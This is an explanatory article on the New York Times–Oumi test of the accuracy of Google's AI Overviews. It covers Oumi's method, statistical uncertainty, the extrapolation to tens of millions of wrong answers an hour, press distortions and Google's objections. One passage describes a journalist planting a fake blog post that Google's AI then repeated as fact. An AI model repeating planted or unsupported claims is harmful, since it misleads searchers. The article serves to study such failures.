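# How many wrong answers do Google's AI Overviews give? The New York Times–Oumi estimate and the reactions to it

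## What are AI Overviews, and what did The New York Times report about them?

An AI Overview is a short summary that a language model writes and Google shows at the top of some search results, with links to its sources. Someone who asks Google when a museum opened may read the year in the summary and never open a page. Google launched the feature in the United States in May 2024 at I/O, its annual developer conference, according to 9to5Google. Google's help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, now lists more than 200 countries and territories where the feature is available.

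In April 2026 The New York Times published the results of a test of Google's AI Overviews by the start-up Oumi. About one in ten of the summaries gave a wrong answer. The Times estimated that, at the volume of searches Google handles, this rate comes to tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Google disputed the test.

### How Google produces an AI Overview

A language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large body of it. AI Overviews use models from Gemini, Google's family of models. A language model can answer a question from its training alone, but an AI Overview also involves a search. According to Google's public explainer, *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), a customised Gemini model works with Google's existing search ranking systems and its Knowledge Graph, a store of facts about people, places and things. The ranking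 systems find pages relevant to the query. The model writes a summary that those pages should support, and Google adds links to them so that readers can check the summary or read further.

Google has defended the feature from the start by pointing to this design. When some strange answers drew public criticism soon after the launch, the company replied in a blog post, *AI Overviews*, that the feature works "very differently than chatbots". In the 2025 explainer, Google wrote that the summaries "generally don't 'hallucinate'" in the way that other products might, because they are meant to show only what good web results support. A model hallucinates when it produces a confident-sounding statement that has no basis in the material it had to work from.

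Google shows AI Overviews for some searches and not for others. They appear when Google's systems estimate that a summary will add something to the ordinary results and have high confidence in its quality. The company tries to keep the summaries away from highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics, and may leave them out for breaking news, where facts change quickly. It also tries to limit them in what it calls data voids, which are uncommon or nonsensical searches for which the web has little good material. Any count of wrong answers across Google depends directly on the feature's coverage, which is the share of all searches that show an AI Overview.

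Users cannot turn AI Overviews off, but after a search they can choose a filter that shows only web links. Google warns on its help page that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes", and asks people in fine print under each summary to double-check it.

In March 2025, Google said more than a billion people used AI Overviews. By May 2026 the number was over 2.5 billion a month, according to *I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026), the published version of the Google chief executive's conference speech. Fortune (2026) reported the same number from the event. These figures count users, so they do not show how many summaries each person sees or how many searches produce one.

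Two other Google products, the Gemini app and AI Mode, are easy to confuse with AI Overviews, but the Times article concerns neither. The Gemini app is a chatbot separate from the search engine, with 900 million monthly users in May 2026. Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that assesses technology for families, describes AI Mode as a chatbot-like interface inside Google Search, where people can attach files and ask follow-up questions. In July 2026, Pichai (2026) told investors in the *Q2 2026 earnings call* that Google had recently joined AI Overviews and AI Mode into a single search experience. The test results describe AI Overviews before that change, in October 2025 and February 2026.

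### The article and its examples

On 7 April 2026 the Times published *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?*, by Mickle, Metz and colleagues. Other newspapers reprinted it without all of its examples, including the Miami Herald, under the title *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*. The reporters asked Oumi, a company that offers tools for building custom AI models, some of them free and open-source, to test the accuracy of AI Overviews. A week after the article, Oumi published its own account, *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026). According to Webb, the Times had come across HallOumi, an Oumi model that checks whether given source texts support a claim, and saw that it could be used to examine AI Overviews.

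The article opens with a case that was not part of the test. In late 2025, Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, saw a news story that the wife of the wrestler Hulk Hogan might sue over his death. Punwasi had not known that Hogan was dead, so he asked Google when it had happened. The AI Overview read, "There are no credible reports of Hulk Hogan being deceased." The search result just below it was a Daily Mail article with Hogan's death in the headline.

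In the second case, Google's AI Overview linked to poor sources. Asked when Bob Marley's home in Kingston, Jamaica, became a museum, it answered 1987. The museum opened on 11 May 1986, the fifth anniversary of Marley's death, and Jamaica's Daily Gleaner reported the opening the next day. None of the three linked pages established the right year. A Facebook post by Marley's daughter Cedella had photographs of a visit but no opening date, a travel blog was inexact about the date, and the museum's Wikipedia entry contained both 1986 and 1987.

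One question was what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was inducted into the Classical Music Hall of Fame. According to the AI Overview, there was no record of his induction, even though it linked to the organisation's own website, which lists Ma among 165 inductees since 1998.

Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews*, a search-industry trade press summary of the Times article, mentions another of the paper's examples. Google gave the right age at death for the former baseball pitcher Dick Drago but the wrong date of death. Such an answer is awkward to score. If the question asked only for his age, the answer is correct despite the false date. Oumi's accuracy figures follow that rule. Webb explains that they cover only the answer to the question, not whatever else the AI Overview contains.

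The reporters also described how outsiders can plant answers, a weakness that the test did not measure. Lily Ray, who works on AI search at the marketing agency Amsive, told them that anyone can pass for an expert by writing a blog post claiming to be one. Thomas Germain, a co-host of a BBC podcast, tried this with a post listing the tech journalists who were best at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited an invented championship in South Dakota. A day later, Google ranked him first too and cited the invented win. Ned Adriance, a Google spokesperson, responded that most such examples are searches that people would not really make.

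### The test results

A handful of bad answers cannot show how often AI Overviews are wrong, so Oumi used a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that researchers use to compare AI systems. It chose SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released in 2024. Each question has one reference answer, which the test counts as correct. If the reference answer is 1986, an AI Overview that gives 1987 counts as wrong.

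Oumi ran the questions through Google Search in October 2025 and again in February 2026. According to the article, the most complex questions went to Gemini 2 in the first round. Google switched to Gemini 3 in steps between the two rounds. From November 2025 it sent only the hardest questions to the new model, according to Engadget's *Gemini 3 is now Google's default model for AI Overviews*. PPC Land (2026) reported that Gemini 3 became the default for AI Overviews worldwide on 27 January 2026.

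Mickle and colleagues reported that the answers were accurate 85% of the time in October and 91% in February. The error rate, the share of assessed AI Overviews whose answer disagrees with the reference answer, therefore fell from 15% to 9%. The "one in ten" cited in the later debate is the February error rate, rounded. For comparison, the reporters cited a test by Google in which Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time. Google said AI Overviews do better than the model by itself because they draw on the search engine before answering.

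Oumi used an AI grader rather than people to mark the thousands of summaries. An AI grader is a language model that marks another model's answers, in this case by comparing each summary with the reference answer. According to the article in the Miami Herald, this is the only efficient way to check so many answers, but the grader can make mistakes too. The article also mentions that Google may show one AI Overview that is right and another that is wrong for the same query sent twice within seconds, so a single search per question catches only one of the answers that users might see.

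Oumi also used a version of HallOumi to check whether the linked sources supported the answers. An AI Overview is ungrounded if it contains at least one claim that the linked sources do not fully support, whether or not the claim is true. For example, if the AI Overview had answered the Marley question with "1986" and linked only to Cedella Marley's photographs, the answer would have been correct but ungrounded. Although accuracy improved between October and February, the share of correct answers that were ungrounded rose from 37% to 56% with the newer model.

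Manos Koukoumidis, Oumi's chief executive, considered this as important as the errors. "Even when the answer is true, how can you know it is true?" he asked in the article. The reporters also looked at which sites the AI Overviews linked to. Among 5,380 sources cited during the analysis, Facebook was the second most common and Reddit the fourth. Accurate AI Overviews cited Facebook 5% of the time and inaccurate ones 7%, a small difference.

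People in the industry disagreed on whether 91% is a good score. Pratik Verma, chief executive of Okahu, a company that helps others understand and use AI, told the reporters that Google's technology was about as accurate as any of the leading systems, but advised never trusting a single source. Others, whom the reporters did not name, worried that ordinary users may not realise that the summaries need checking.

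Other outlets picked up a sentence near the top of the article. Citing Oumi's analysis, Mickle and colleagues wrote that since Google processes more than five trillion searches a year, it provides "tens of millions of erroneous answers every hour", or hundreds of thousands every minute. This hourly estimate, the number of wrong AI Overviews that Google shows per hour, is an extrapolation. It applies the error rate measured on a sample, some of the SimpleQA questions, to everything that people type into Google. Besides the error rate, it requires the number of searches and the coverage. It also requires the sample to resemble the whole, which Google disputed. Adriance told the Times that the study had "serious holes", because SimpleQA itself contains incorrect information and its questions do not reflect what people actually search for.

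## How did Oumi arrive at an error rate of about 10%?

Oumi based its error rate on its February 2026 round, in which it found 137 wrong answers among 1,609 AI Overviews, or 8.5% before rounding. The "one in ten" figure used in the later debate is almost a fifth higher, so any count of wrong answers based on it is too high by the same proportion.

### How Oumi marked an AI Overview

Webb described the procedure in Oumi's post of 14 April 2026. Each search began with a SimpleQA question. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's paper on the benchmark, gives the example of who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, with Michio Sugeno as the reference answer.

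A program opened a browser and ran the question as a Google search. Google is quick to block automated traffic. Playwright, the usual tool for controlling a browser, triggered Google's test for robots, so Oumi switched to Patchright, a modified version that hides the signs of automation. If the results included an AI Overview, the program expanded it, took a screenshot and recorded the links. A second model then converted the screenshot into text.

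If no AI Overview appeared, the program waited a minute and tried again, up to several times. These retries could affect the result, because a summary that appeared only on the third attempt may be one that Google usually withholds for lack of confidence in its quality. Oumi counts it the same as a summary that appears every time.

Testing through the public search page lets researchers see what users see. For *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, Ortiz (2026) interviewed Maarten Sap, who works on language processing at Carnegie Mellon University. Sap considered this a good method and the only one available, since products like this rarely offer researchers a more controlled way to test them.

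The program also downloaded the linked pages. Most links in AI Overviews lead to a text fragment, which is a particular passage on a page. Oumi extracted these passages to compare the summary with the exact text that Google presented as its evidence.

Two AI models then graded each AI Overview. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, compared the AI Overview with the reference answer and marked it correct or wrong. HallOumi++, an unreleased successor to HallOumi, compared the AI Overview with the linked passages, without using the reference answer, and marked each claim as supported or unsupported.

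The Bob Marley question shows how the two graders' results can differ. An AI Overview that dates the museum to 1987 is wrong, but the claim has support if one of the linked passages gives that year. Only GPT-5's marks enter the error rate, so mistakes by HallOumi++ cannot change it. The press has sometimes confused the two graders. Ortiz, summarising Google's objections, says that HallOumi assessed accuracy, but GPT-5 did.

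Finally, people at Oumi checked a small sample of the graders' marks by hand.

### From 4,326 questions to 1,609 answers

According to the Miami Herald article, Oumi's analysis "focused on 4,326 Google searches" in both rounds. That is the number of questions in SimpleQA, not the number of answers that Oumi marked. Search Engine Roundtable's *New Study Points to Holes In AI Overviews* (2026) confused the two, giving the accuracy figures as shares of 4,326 AI Overviews. The February breakdown that Webb published covers 1,609 of the questions, or 37%.

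Oumi excluded the other questions for two reasons. For some, Google showed no AI Overview, even after the retries. For the rest, the AI Overview had at least one link that didn't lead to a text fragment Oumi's program could find, such as a link to a PDF or to a whole web page.

This rule makes sense for HallOumi++, which needs the passages, but it is unnecessary for the error rate, because GPT-5 could compare an answer with the reference answer without seeing any links. Oumi could have calculated the error rate from every AI Overview it captured. Webb does not report that figure or say how many AI Overviews the link rule removed.

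Oumi probably set aside a large number of summaries because of their links. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, got an AI Overview for 86% of a sample from Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions people had typed into Google. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, got one for 65% of trending searches phrased as questions. At these rates, the 4,326 SimpleQA questions would produce roughly 2,800 to 3,700 AI Overviews before any retries, so Oumi may have set aside between 1,200 and 2,100.

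Leaving out those summaries would skew the error rate if they were more or less accurate than the rest. They may have been less accurate, because an AI Overview that can cite an exact passage from each of its sources may well rest on better evidence than one that cannot. If Oumi excluded 2,100 summaries and 15% of them were wrong, the error rate for all AI Overviews on SimpleQA would be about 12%. If only 5% of them were wrong, it would be 6.5%. The 15% and 5% are invented for illustration, but they show that the selection could move the result by several points in either direction.

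### How precise is the 8.5%?

The simplest source of uncertainty is sampling error. Even if Oumi's 1,609 questions were a random draw from a large stock of similar questions, another draw would give a slightly different error rate. The standard error for a share p among n answers is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.085 × 0.915 / 1,609), or about 0.7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 1.4 points, either side of the estimate, so it runs from about 7.1% to 9.9%. With 4,326 marked answers, the margin would have been 0.8 points.

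Webb writes that Oumi combined its hand checks with a statistical model to place the results within an acceptable range, but does not state the range. The 1.4 points are a minimum because they do not account for how the link rule selected questions, or for the larger problem that SimpleQA questions may differ from what people usually ask Google. They also leave out mistakes by the grader and in the reference answers, which are the subject of Google's objections.

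#### Mistakes by the grader

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how an imperfect AI grader distorts a score. A grader has two rates of success: the share of right answers that it marks right (q₁) and the share of wrong answers that it marks wrong (q₀). If p is the accuracy according to the grader, the true accuracy is

(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

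When most answers are right, the grader has many chances to reject a right answer and few to accept a wrong one, so the raw score tends to make a good system look worse than it is. At Oumi's figure of 91.5% accuracy, the raw score understates accuracy unless GPT-5 is more than about ten times as likely to accept a wrong answer as to reject a right one.

Webb gives neither rate for the grader that marked correctness. It is also unclear which model this was, because Webb names GPT-5 when describing the procedure but GPT-4 in the passage on the hand checks. This may be a slip, but the two models would not make the same number of mistakes.

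SimpleQA's original grader, a ChatGPT model, is a rough yardstick. Wei and colleagues read 300 of its marks and disagreed with two. In a separate check, a person answered 1,000 of the questions, and the grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. The researchers reviewed those 56 by hand and found that 15 were right. Those 15 were only 1.6% of the about 960 right answers, but more than a quarter of the answers marked wrong.

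If GPT-5 rejected right answers equally often and caught every wrong one, the formula would lower Oumi's error rate from 8.5% to 7.1%. If it instead accepted one wrong answer in ten, the rate would be 7.9%. GPT-5 is a much newer model and may make fewer mistakes than this, but it had to find the answer in a summary that usually made several claims, which is harder than marking a name or a date.

To correct the score, Oumi would need a set of answers marked by people, with enough right and wrong ones to estimate the grader's error rate on each. In one example from Lee and colleagues, which used a much weaker grader, a confidence interval ten points wide required about 200 such answers. With very small sets, the corrected estimate and its interval can become unstable, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026).

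Some of the 137 wrong answers may also be AI Overviews that only stated that no information was found. SimpleQA's grader marks such responses "not attempted", because they neither give the reference answer nor contradict it. Oumi reports only correct and wrong answers, so GPT-5 may have had to mark them wrong. They would harm users less than a false date would.

#### Answers that change between searches

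To measure how much AI Overviews vary between identical searches, Grossman and colleagues ran each of 100 queries twice at the same moment, with the same location and type of device, and compared the sources. On average, 66% of the pages that either AI Overview cited appeared in both, compared with 78% for Google's ordinary results. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on Reddit, describes an AI search answer as "one draw from a distribution" and recommends that auditors repeat their queries and include the variation in the uncertainty they report.

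This variation makes Oumi's mark for any single question unreliable, but it affects an average over 1,609 questions less. If the changes are random and independent, they are part of ordinary sampling error, which the 1.4-point margin already covers. The margin does not cover changes that affect many answers at once, such as an update to Google's ranking systems during the test, or a location and browser setting that all of Oumi's searches shared.

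### Did AI Overviews improve between October and February?

Webb does not mention the 85% accuracy that the Times reported for October or say how many answers it was based on. Only 158 questions had a usable AI Overview in both rounds, which suggests that the October sample was much smaller than the February one. If each round had kept questions at random, an overlap of 158 would imply about 425 answers in October. If the same kinds of questions tended to be kept in both rounds, the number would be lower still.

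The Times's figures for October and February are therefore based on largely different questions, and part of the rise to 91% could come from easier questions in February. The 158 shared questions allow a fairer comparison. The table shows Webb's results for them next to those for the full February sample. The last row is calculated from the rows above it.

| | October, Gemini 2 (158 questions) | February, Gemini 3 (same 158) | February, Gemini 3 (all 1,609) |
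|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 11% | 6% | 8.5% |
| Correct, every claim supported | 52% | 38% | 39% |
| Correct, at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% | 52% |
| Ungrounded share of correct answers | 42% | 60% | 57% |

On the 158 shared questions, accuracy rose from 89% to 94%. That is close to the six-point gain in the Times, so a change in the selection of questions probably does not explain the improvement. But five points is only about eight answers, and Webb does not report how many answers changed in each direction, which is needed to judge whether the gain could be chance. If eight answers went from wrong to right and none went the other way, chance is an unlikely explanation. If 13 improved and five got worse, for the same net gain, two equally good systems would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten.

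Accuracy was also higher on the shared questions than on the larger sample in both rounds (89% against 85% in October, and 94% against 91% in February). With so few shared questions, this may be a coincidence. Or Oumi's link rule may have favoured questions that Google answers well, in which case the error rate across all AI Overviews on SimpleQA would be higher than 8.5%.

### Do the linked sources support the answers?

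The table also shows a mistake in the Times article, which said that 37% and 56% of correct answers were ungrounded. Those figures are shares of all 158 answers, because the three groups in Webb's comparison add up to 100% only if wrong answers are included. As shares of correct answers, they would be about 42% and 60%. The Decoder and other outlets repeated the original wording.

The correction makes little difference to the story. By either calculation, more than half of the correct answers in February were ungrounded, and in the full sample the share was 57%. The article also gave no sign that its percentages for ungrounded answers came from 158 questions, while the 91% accuracy figure came from ten times as many.

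The decline in grounding is better established than the gain in accuracy. About 30 more of the 158 answers were correct but ungrounded in February than in October, a change that is hard to attribute to chance regardless of how many answers changed in each direction. Webb suggests that newer models that reason at length before answering may hallucinate more. Google may also have started linking to shorter or different passages, which would have lowered the measured support even if the summaries had stayed the same.

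Oumi also published results for individual claims. The 1,609 AI Overviews in the February sample contained 4,876 claims, about three each, and the linked passages supported 67% of them. The share of fully supported summaries is lower because a single unsupported claim makes a summary ungrounded. The linked passages still supported about half of the claims in the wrong AI Overviews. Some of these claims were presumably side facts, and others may have matched a linked page that was itself wrong.

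Webb calls an AI Overview "trustworthy" if its answer is correct and all its claims are supported. In February, 630 of the 1,609 (39%) met this standard. By this definition 61% were untrustworthy, but the title of the post gives the share as 50%. That figure seems to refer to the 52% that gave the right answer but made at least one unsupported claim.

#### How strict was the test?

The grounding results depend heavily on what counts as support. HallOumi++ checked claims against the linked passages only. A claim would have counted as unsupported even if the evidence for it was two paragraphs further down the same page, where a reader who followed the link could have found it. Webb acknowledges that Google's model may use text outside the linked passages, or sources that it does not show. Webb's conclusion that a third of the claims were hallucinated is therefore too strong.

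Xu and colleagues gave their grader the full text of the linked pages as well as the passages. They found that 11% of claims lacked proper support, compared with Oumi's 33%. Their searches were on trending topics, so the difference in method may explain only part of the gap. They also tested their grader more thoroughly. Two people re-marked 100 of its verdicts and, after settling their disagreements, upheld 98.

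Oumi's published hand check is much smaller. On 25 accurate AI Overviews, HallOumi had a false positive rate of zero and a false negative rate of about 3%. Three percent of 25 is less than one, so these rates must refer to claims, and 25 summaries would contain about 75 of them. Even with no errors on 75 claims, the true error rate could be as high as about 4%. If HallOumi++ wrongly rejected 4% of supported claims, it would label roughly one in nine fully supported three-claim summaries as ungrounded.

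The hand check also looks surprisingly good compared with earlier results. When Oumi (2025) released the first HallOumi, it tested the model on its own benchmark of 2,089 examples. HallOumi's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on supported and unsupported claims, was 74.8%; guessing would score 50%. HallOumi did better than all the larger models in the comparison, the best of which scored 67.3%, but fell far short of the near-perfect record in the hand check.

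HallOumi++ is a later version and may be much better. It sorts claims more finely, with labels such as "inferred", "embellishment" and "common knowledge", but Webb does not explain which of these count as unsupported in the results. If a summary mentions that Kingston is in Jamaica and the linked passage does not, the whole summary counts as ungrounded on a strict reading, although few readers would want a source for that fact.

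### Oumi's commercial interest

Oumi offers tools for detecting unsupported claims, so it benefits if people worry about them. VentureBeat covered the first HallOumi as a product that could make businesses more willing to use AI. Webb's post about the Google test also promotes Oumi's platform for building similar models and offers free credits to new users.

The first HallOumi models are free to download, although Oumi licenses the simpler classifier version for non-commercial use only. Oumi had not released HallOumi++ when Webb published the results, so outsiders could not repeat the grounding test with the same grader.

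The error rate depends much less on Oumi's own products. The questions, the reference answers and the model that graded the answers for correctness all came from OpenAI, and anyone can put the same questions to Google. Oumi still made choices that could affect the result, especially the rule about links and the instructions it gave the grader. Webb's post does not include those instructions or the individual marks, which other researchers would need to check the 137 wrong answers.

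## How did the error rate become tens of millions of wrong answers an hour?

Five trillion searches a year is about 571 million an hour. If every search showed an AI Overview and 9% of the summaries were wrong, Google would show about 51 million wrong answers an hour. Only the 9% comes from Oumi's test. The number of searches comes from Google's advertising business, and the Times did not publish its calculation or say what share of searches it assumed show an AI Overview.

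### Where the five trillion comes from

Google published its annual search figure on 3 March 2025 in a blog post for advertisers, *AI, personalization and the future of shopping* (Srinivasan, 2025). The vice president in charge of Google's ads and commerce products wrote, "We already see more than 5 trillion searches on Google annually." The only source is a footnote: "Google Internal Data, Jan 2025."

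Google said "more than" five trillion, so the figure is a minimum. Search Engine Land noted the same day, in *Google now sees more than 5 trillion searches per year*, that outsiders still did not know how much higher the total was. Google's previous figure was also a minimum. In 2016 the company spoke of "trillions" of searches and confirmed to Search Engine Land that this meant at least two trillion.

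An outside estimate partly supports the number. Hours after Google's post, Rand Fishkin, who studies search behaviour, published an estimate of 5.9 trillion searches a year, based on a panel of users run by the data company Datos. Fishkin thought this was probably a little high, because the panel over-represents wealthier countries, where people search more. With 5.9 trillion searches a year, the estimate of wrong answers would rise from 51 million an hour to 61 million.

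The figure was also 15 months old when the Times used it, though Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Answers Over 5 Trillion Searches Per Year* (2025) had called the data "pretty fresh" the day after the post appeared. Google (2025) repeated the sentence in another advertising post that May. A year later, the Daily Tribune's *Google powers up in scam war* (2026), a Philippine newspaper report on a briefing by another Google advertising executive, still gave "about five trillion" and added that the volume was growing. According to Kanchwala, in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*, Google's chief executive said with the company's third-quarter results for 2026 that searches were growing faster than at any time in five years.

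*Study*, Popular Science's article on the Times test, presents the minimum search count from January 2025 as a forecast that Google "will process over five trillion searches in 2026". The line under its headline gives "over 4 trillion".

Srinivasan did not say what counts as a search, so it is unclear whether Google's total of five trillion a year includes visual searches made with Google Lens, which start from a photograph instead of typed words. The Daily Tribune reported that people make more than 25 billion of these a month. That is more than 300 billion a year, or about 6% of five trillion. Oumi tested only typed questions.

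### The calculation

The hourly estimate is

wrong AI Overviews per hour = (searches per year ÷ 8,760) × coverage × error rate,

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The table gives the results for five trillion searches and a coverage of 100%. The first row uses Oumi's February error rate before rounding and the last its October rate.

| Error rate | Per minute | Per hour | Per day | Per year |
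|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | 0.81 million | 49 million | 1.16 billion | 425 billion |
| 9% | 0.86 million | 51 million | 1.23 billion | 450 billion |
| 10% | 0.95 million | 57 million | 1.37 billion | 500 billion |
| 15% | 1.43 million | 86 million | 2.05 billion | 750 billion |

The Times wrote of "tens of millions" of wrong answers an hour and hundreds of thousands a minute. The 9% and 10% rows fit both phrases, so the reporters may have multiplied all searches by the error rate. But the phrases could also fit if far fewer searches showed an AI Overview. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, AI Overviews would need to appear on only 39% of searches at an error rate of 9%. If it means at least 10 million, 20% of searches would be enough, which still gives about 170,000 wrong answers a minute.

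It is also uncertain who did the multiplication, but it was probably the newspaper. Webb, in Oumi's own account, gives no hourly figure, search volume or coverage, and says only that people search "googols" of times a year (a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros). But Landymore's Futurism article, *Analysis Finds That Google's AI Overviews Are Providing Misinformation at a Scale*, credits the hourly figure to Oumi's analysis.

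Google certainly doesn't show an AI Overview for every search. Xu and colleagues got one for only 13.7% of 55,393 trending searches, and Ortiz warned readers that the Times's figures are hard to pin down for this reason. Applying Oumi's 9% error rate to all searches counts errors in summaries that Google never showed.

The calculation also assumes that AI Overviews are wrong as often on ordinary searches as on SimpleQA questions, but many searches are very different from those questions. According to Srinivasan's post, people shop on Google more than a billion times a day, and a search comparing running shoes has no reference answer. The error rate on everyday searches could be higher or lower than 9%.

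Coverage affects the result more than the other two inputs do. Replacing five trillion searches with Fishkin's 5.9 trillion raises the result by 18%, about as much as rounding the error rate up to 10% does. Cutting coverage from 100% to 20% divides the result by five.

Even with perfect inputs, the calculation would only give the number of times Google displayed a wrong answer. If a thousand people search for the year the Marley museum opened and are all shown 1987, that counts as a thousand wrong answers, even if some of them scrolled past the summary or already knew the right year.

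### How the figure changed in the press

Many outlets repeated the Times's wording. Others redid the calculation or mixed up the units, and their results range from a few hundred thousand to 57 million wrong answers an hour.

TechSpot, a technology news site, reported the highest figure, "more than 57 million inaccurate answers each hour", or nearly a million a minute. This is the figure in the 10% row of the table. TechSpot had rounded the error rate up to one in ten and counted every search, without mentioning that some searches show no AI Overview. Search Engine Land had calculated the figure of 571 million searches an hour a year earlier, on the day of Google's post.

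Later articles gave the 57 million figure more authority than it deserved. *Study claims nearly 1 in 10 Google AI answers contain errors* (Çelebi, 2026) credited it to the Times, which had given only the rounded wording. *Google's AI Search Spits Out Millions of Wrong Answers Every Hour* (Landes) derived it from "error rates between 9-15%". That range would give 51 to 86 million, and the 15% is the October error rate. Landes mentioned that estimates of coverage vary but left coverage out of the calculation.

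In *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, an article for TechRepublic, Chandler (2026) did include the share of searches that show an AI Overview, which the article assumes is half. Half of five trillion searches a year, times 9%, is 225 billion wrong answers a year, which is 616.4 million a day, or about 26 million an hour. The arithmetic is right, and this is the most transparent of the press versions because it states its assumption. But Chandler gives no source for the 50%, and such a rough guess doesn't justify giving the daily figure to four digits. The article also credits the daily figure to Oumi, and describes the 225 billion as an upper limit ("up to"), although the search volume used to calculate it is a minimum.

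Several reports instead understated the estimate, mostly by confusing hours with days or minutes. Reid (2026), in *Google responds to study suggesting millions of its AI Overviews are actually factually wrong*, wrote that the summaries are wrong "tens of millions of times per day". This is the Times's hourly figure presented as a daily one, which makes it too low by a factor of 24. *Don't Trust It Blindly! The New York Times Tests Google AI Overview* (2026), from the Taiwanese technology site King of Computer Media, gives the figure as hundreds of thousands an hour, which is the Times's figure for a minute. Its daily figure of several million is based on the same mistake.

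The Korean site Digital Today reported millions of wrong answers an hour and tens of millions a day. These figures are consistent only if the hourly number is about four million or less. The coverage that Digital Today drew on had probably already reduced "tens of millions" an hour to "millions", and someone then multiplied a small number of millions by 24. Search Engine Land's summary of the Times article gave "millions" of inaccurate answers every day under the headline but tens of millions every hour in the text, which would be at least 240 million a day.

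The next table converts these figures to hourly ones. Its last column shows the coverage needed to produce each hourly figure, assuming five trillion searches and a 9% error rate.

| Source | Figure as published | Per hour | Coverage required |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Times | Tens of millions an hour | 10 to 100 million | 20% or more |
| TechSpot | More than 57 million an hour | 57 million | 111% (impossible) |
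| Chandler | 616.4 million a day | 26 million | 50% |
| Reid | Tens of millions a day | 0.4 to 4 million | 1% to 8% |
| King of Computer Media | Hundreds of thousands an hour | 0.1 to 1 million | 0.2% to 2% |

TechSpot rounded the error rate up to 10%. At the unrounded rate, its figure would require more AI Overviews than there are searches. The two lowest figures would require AI Overviews to appear in a much smaller share of searches than even the 13.7% that Xu and colleagues found for trending searches. Neither article mentions this share, so a deliberate correction for it cannot explain the low figures.

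Some outlets also changed what the percentage measures. The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Millions of Misinformation Answers Daily* (2026) is an entry in a database of AI incidents kept by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. According to the entry, AI Overviews give "factually incorrect or unsupported answers in about 9-15% of search results". The 9% and 15% are shares of AI Overviews, not of all search results, and they cover only incorrect answers. Including unsupported answers would raise the February share to 61%. An AI system wrote the summary, and a notice on the page states that it does not represent the OECD's official views. Popular Science made a similar mistake in Google's favour, reporting that nine in ten summaries were correct and "reputably sourced", when only 39% were correct and fully supported.

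### From wrong answers to "lies"

Oumi's *Newsroom* page, which collects the company's press coverage, lists 22 headlines from April 2026 about the test. Six give an hourly number, and all six use "millions" instead of the Times's "tens of millions". "Millions" is correct for 51 million, but a reader who takes it to mean two or three million will underestimate the number by a factor of about twenty.

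The wording for the errors changed as well. Five of the 22 headlines call them misinformation, and four use "lies" or "lying", including "Testing suggests Google's AI Overviews tell millions of lies per hour". Only two lead with the accuracy and omit the errors. One of those is from The Decoder, whose article still reported millions of wrong answers an hour.

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes in order to deceive, and an error rate cannot show belief or intent. HallOumi++ can label an unsupported claim a "lie", but Webb does not report how often it did so. "Misinformation" is easier to defend because many people use it for any false information, whether or not someone meant to mislead, though it still suggests something more serious than getting a museum's opening date wrong by a year.

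Some articles use a strong word only in the headline. Engage Web, a British marketing agency, titled its post *Google AI Overviews criticised for widespread 'lies' to users*, with "lies" in quotation marks, but the text quotes nobody using the word and refers to "wrong or misleading answers". The agency also counts people instead of answers, warning that mistakes could affect millions of people every day.

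The full headline of Landymore's article calls the scale of the misinformation "Possibly Unprecedented in the History of Human Civilization". Landymore cites no researcher for this and does not compare the scale with that of any earlier source of false information. The Engage Web post reports a very similar claim, that the impact is unlike anything seen before in human history, and attributes it to "some researchers" without naming them.

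## What did Google object to, and do its objections hold?

Google objected to the reference answers in SimpleQA, the use of an AI grader and the choice of questions. The first objection weakens the 9% figure most, since faulty reference answers could account for about a third of the errors Oumi counted. The objection to the grader matters less, and it is unclear whether more typical questions would raise or lower the error rate.

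In its April 2026 reply to the Times, which the Miami Herald reprinted, Google raised only the first and last of these objections. In July a Google spokesperson gave a longer version to Ortiz, whose article appeared in The Deep View, an AI news publication. The spokesperson called SimpleQA "an old benchmark that is known for being full of errors" and objected that Oumi had used "one AI to grade another". The spokesperson also said that the Gemini models behind AI Overviews "lead the industry in accuracy" and that the summaries meet the same standard as Google's other search features. According to Webb, Google would have preferred a test on SimpleQA Verified, a smaller set that its researchers made by re-checking OpenAI's questions and removing some of them.

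SimpleQA's age does little harm by itself, because OpenAI allowed only questions whose answers would not change. Its age may even have helped Google, since the questions and answers have been online since 2024 and newer models may have seen them in training. In *SimpleQA Verified*, a page about its own runs of Google's version of the test, the research group Epoch AI says it suspects that one model, Qwen3-Max-Instruct, did.

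### Wrong reference answers

People whom OpenAI calls AI trainers wrote its questions. According to Wei and colleagues, each trainer wrote a question with a single, permanent answer and linked to a page that supported it. The wording had to rule out other answers. A trainer could not ask "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?", because both Chicago and the name of a law firm would be right, and had to ask which city or which company instead. A second trainer then answered the question without seeing the first one's answer. OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched, the second trainer considered the answer indisputable, and the sources came from at least two websites.

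OpenAI estimated how many bad questions remained from the same 1,000 answers by a third trainer in which it had found mistakes by the grader. Of these answers, 41 really did disagree with the reference answer. The third trainer was at fault in 13 cases, having answered incompletely or misread a source. The other 28 involved real problems, and Wei and colleagues concluded that around 3% of SimpleQA is faulty.

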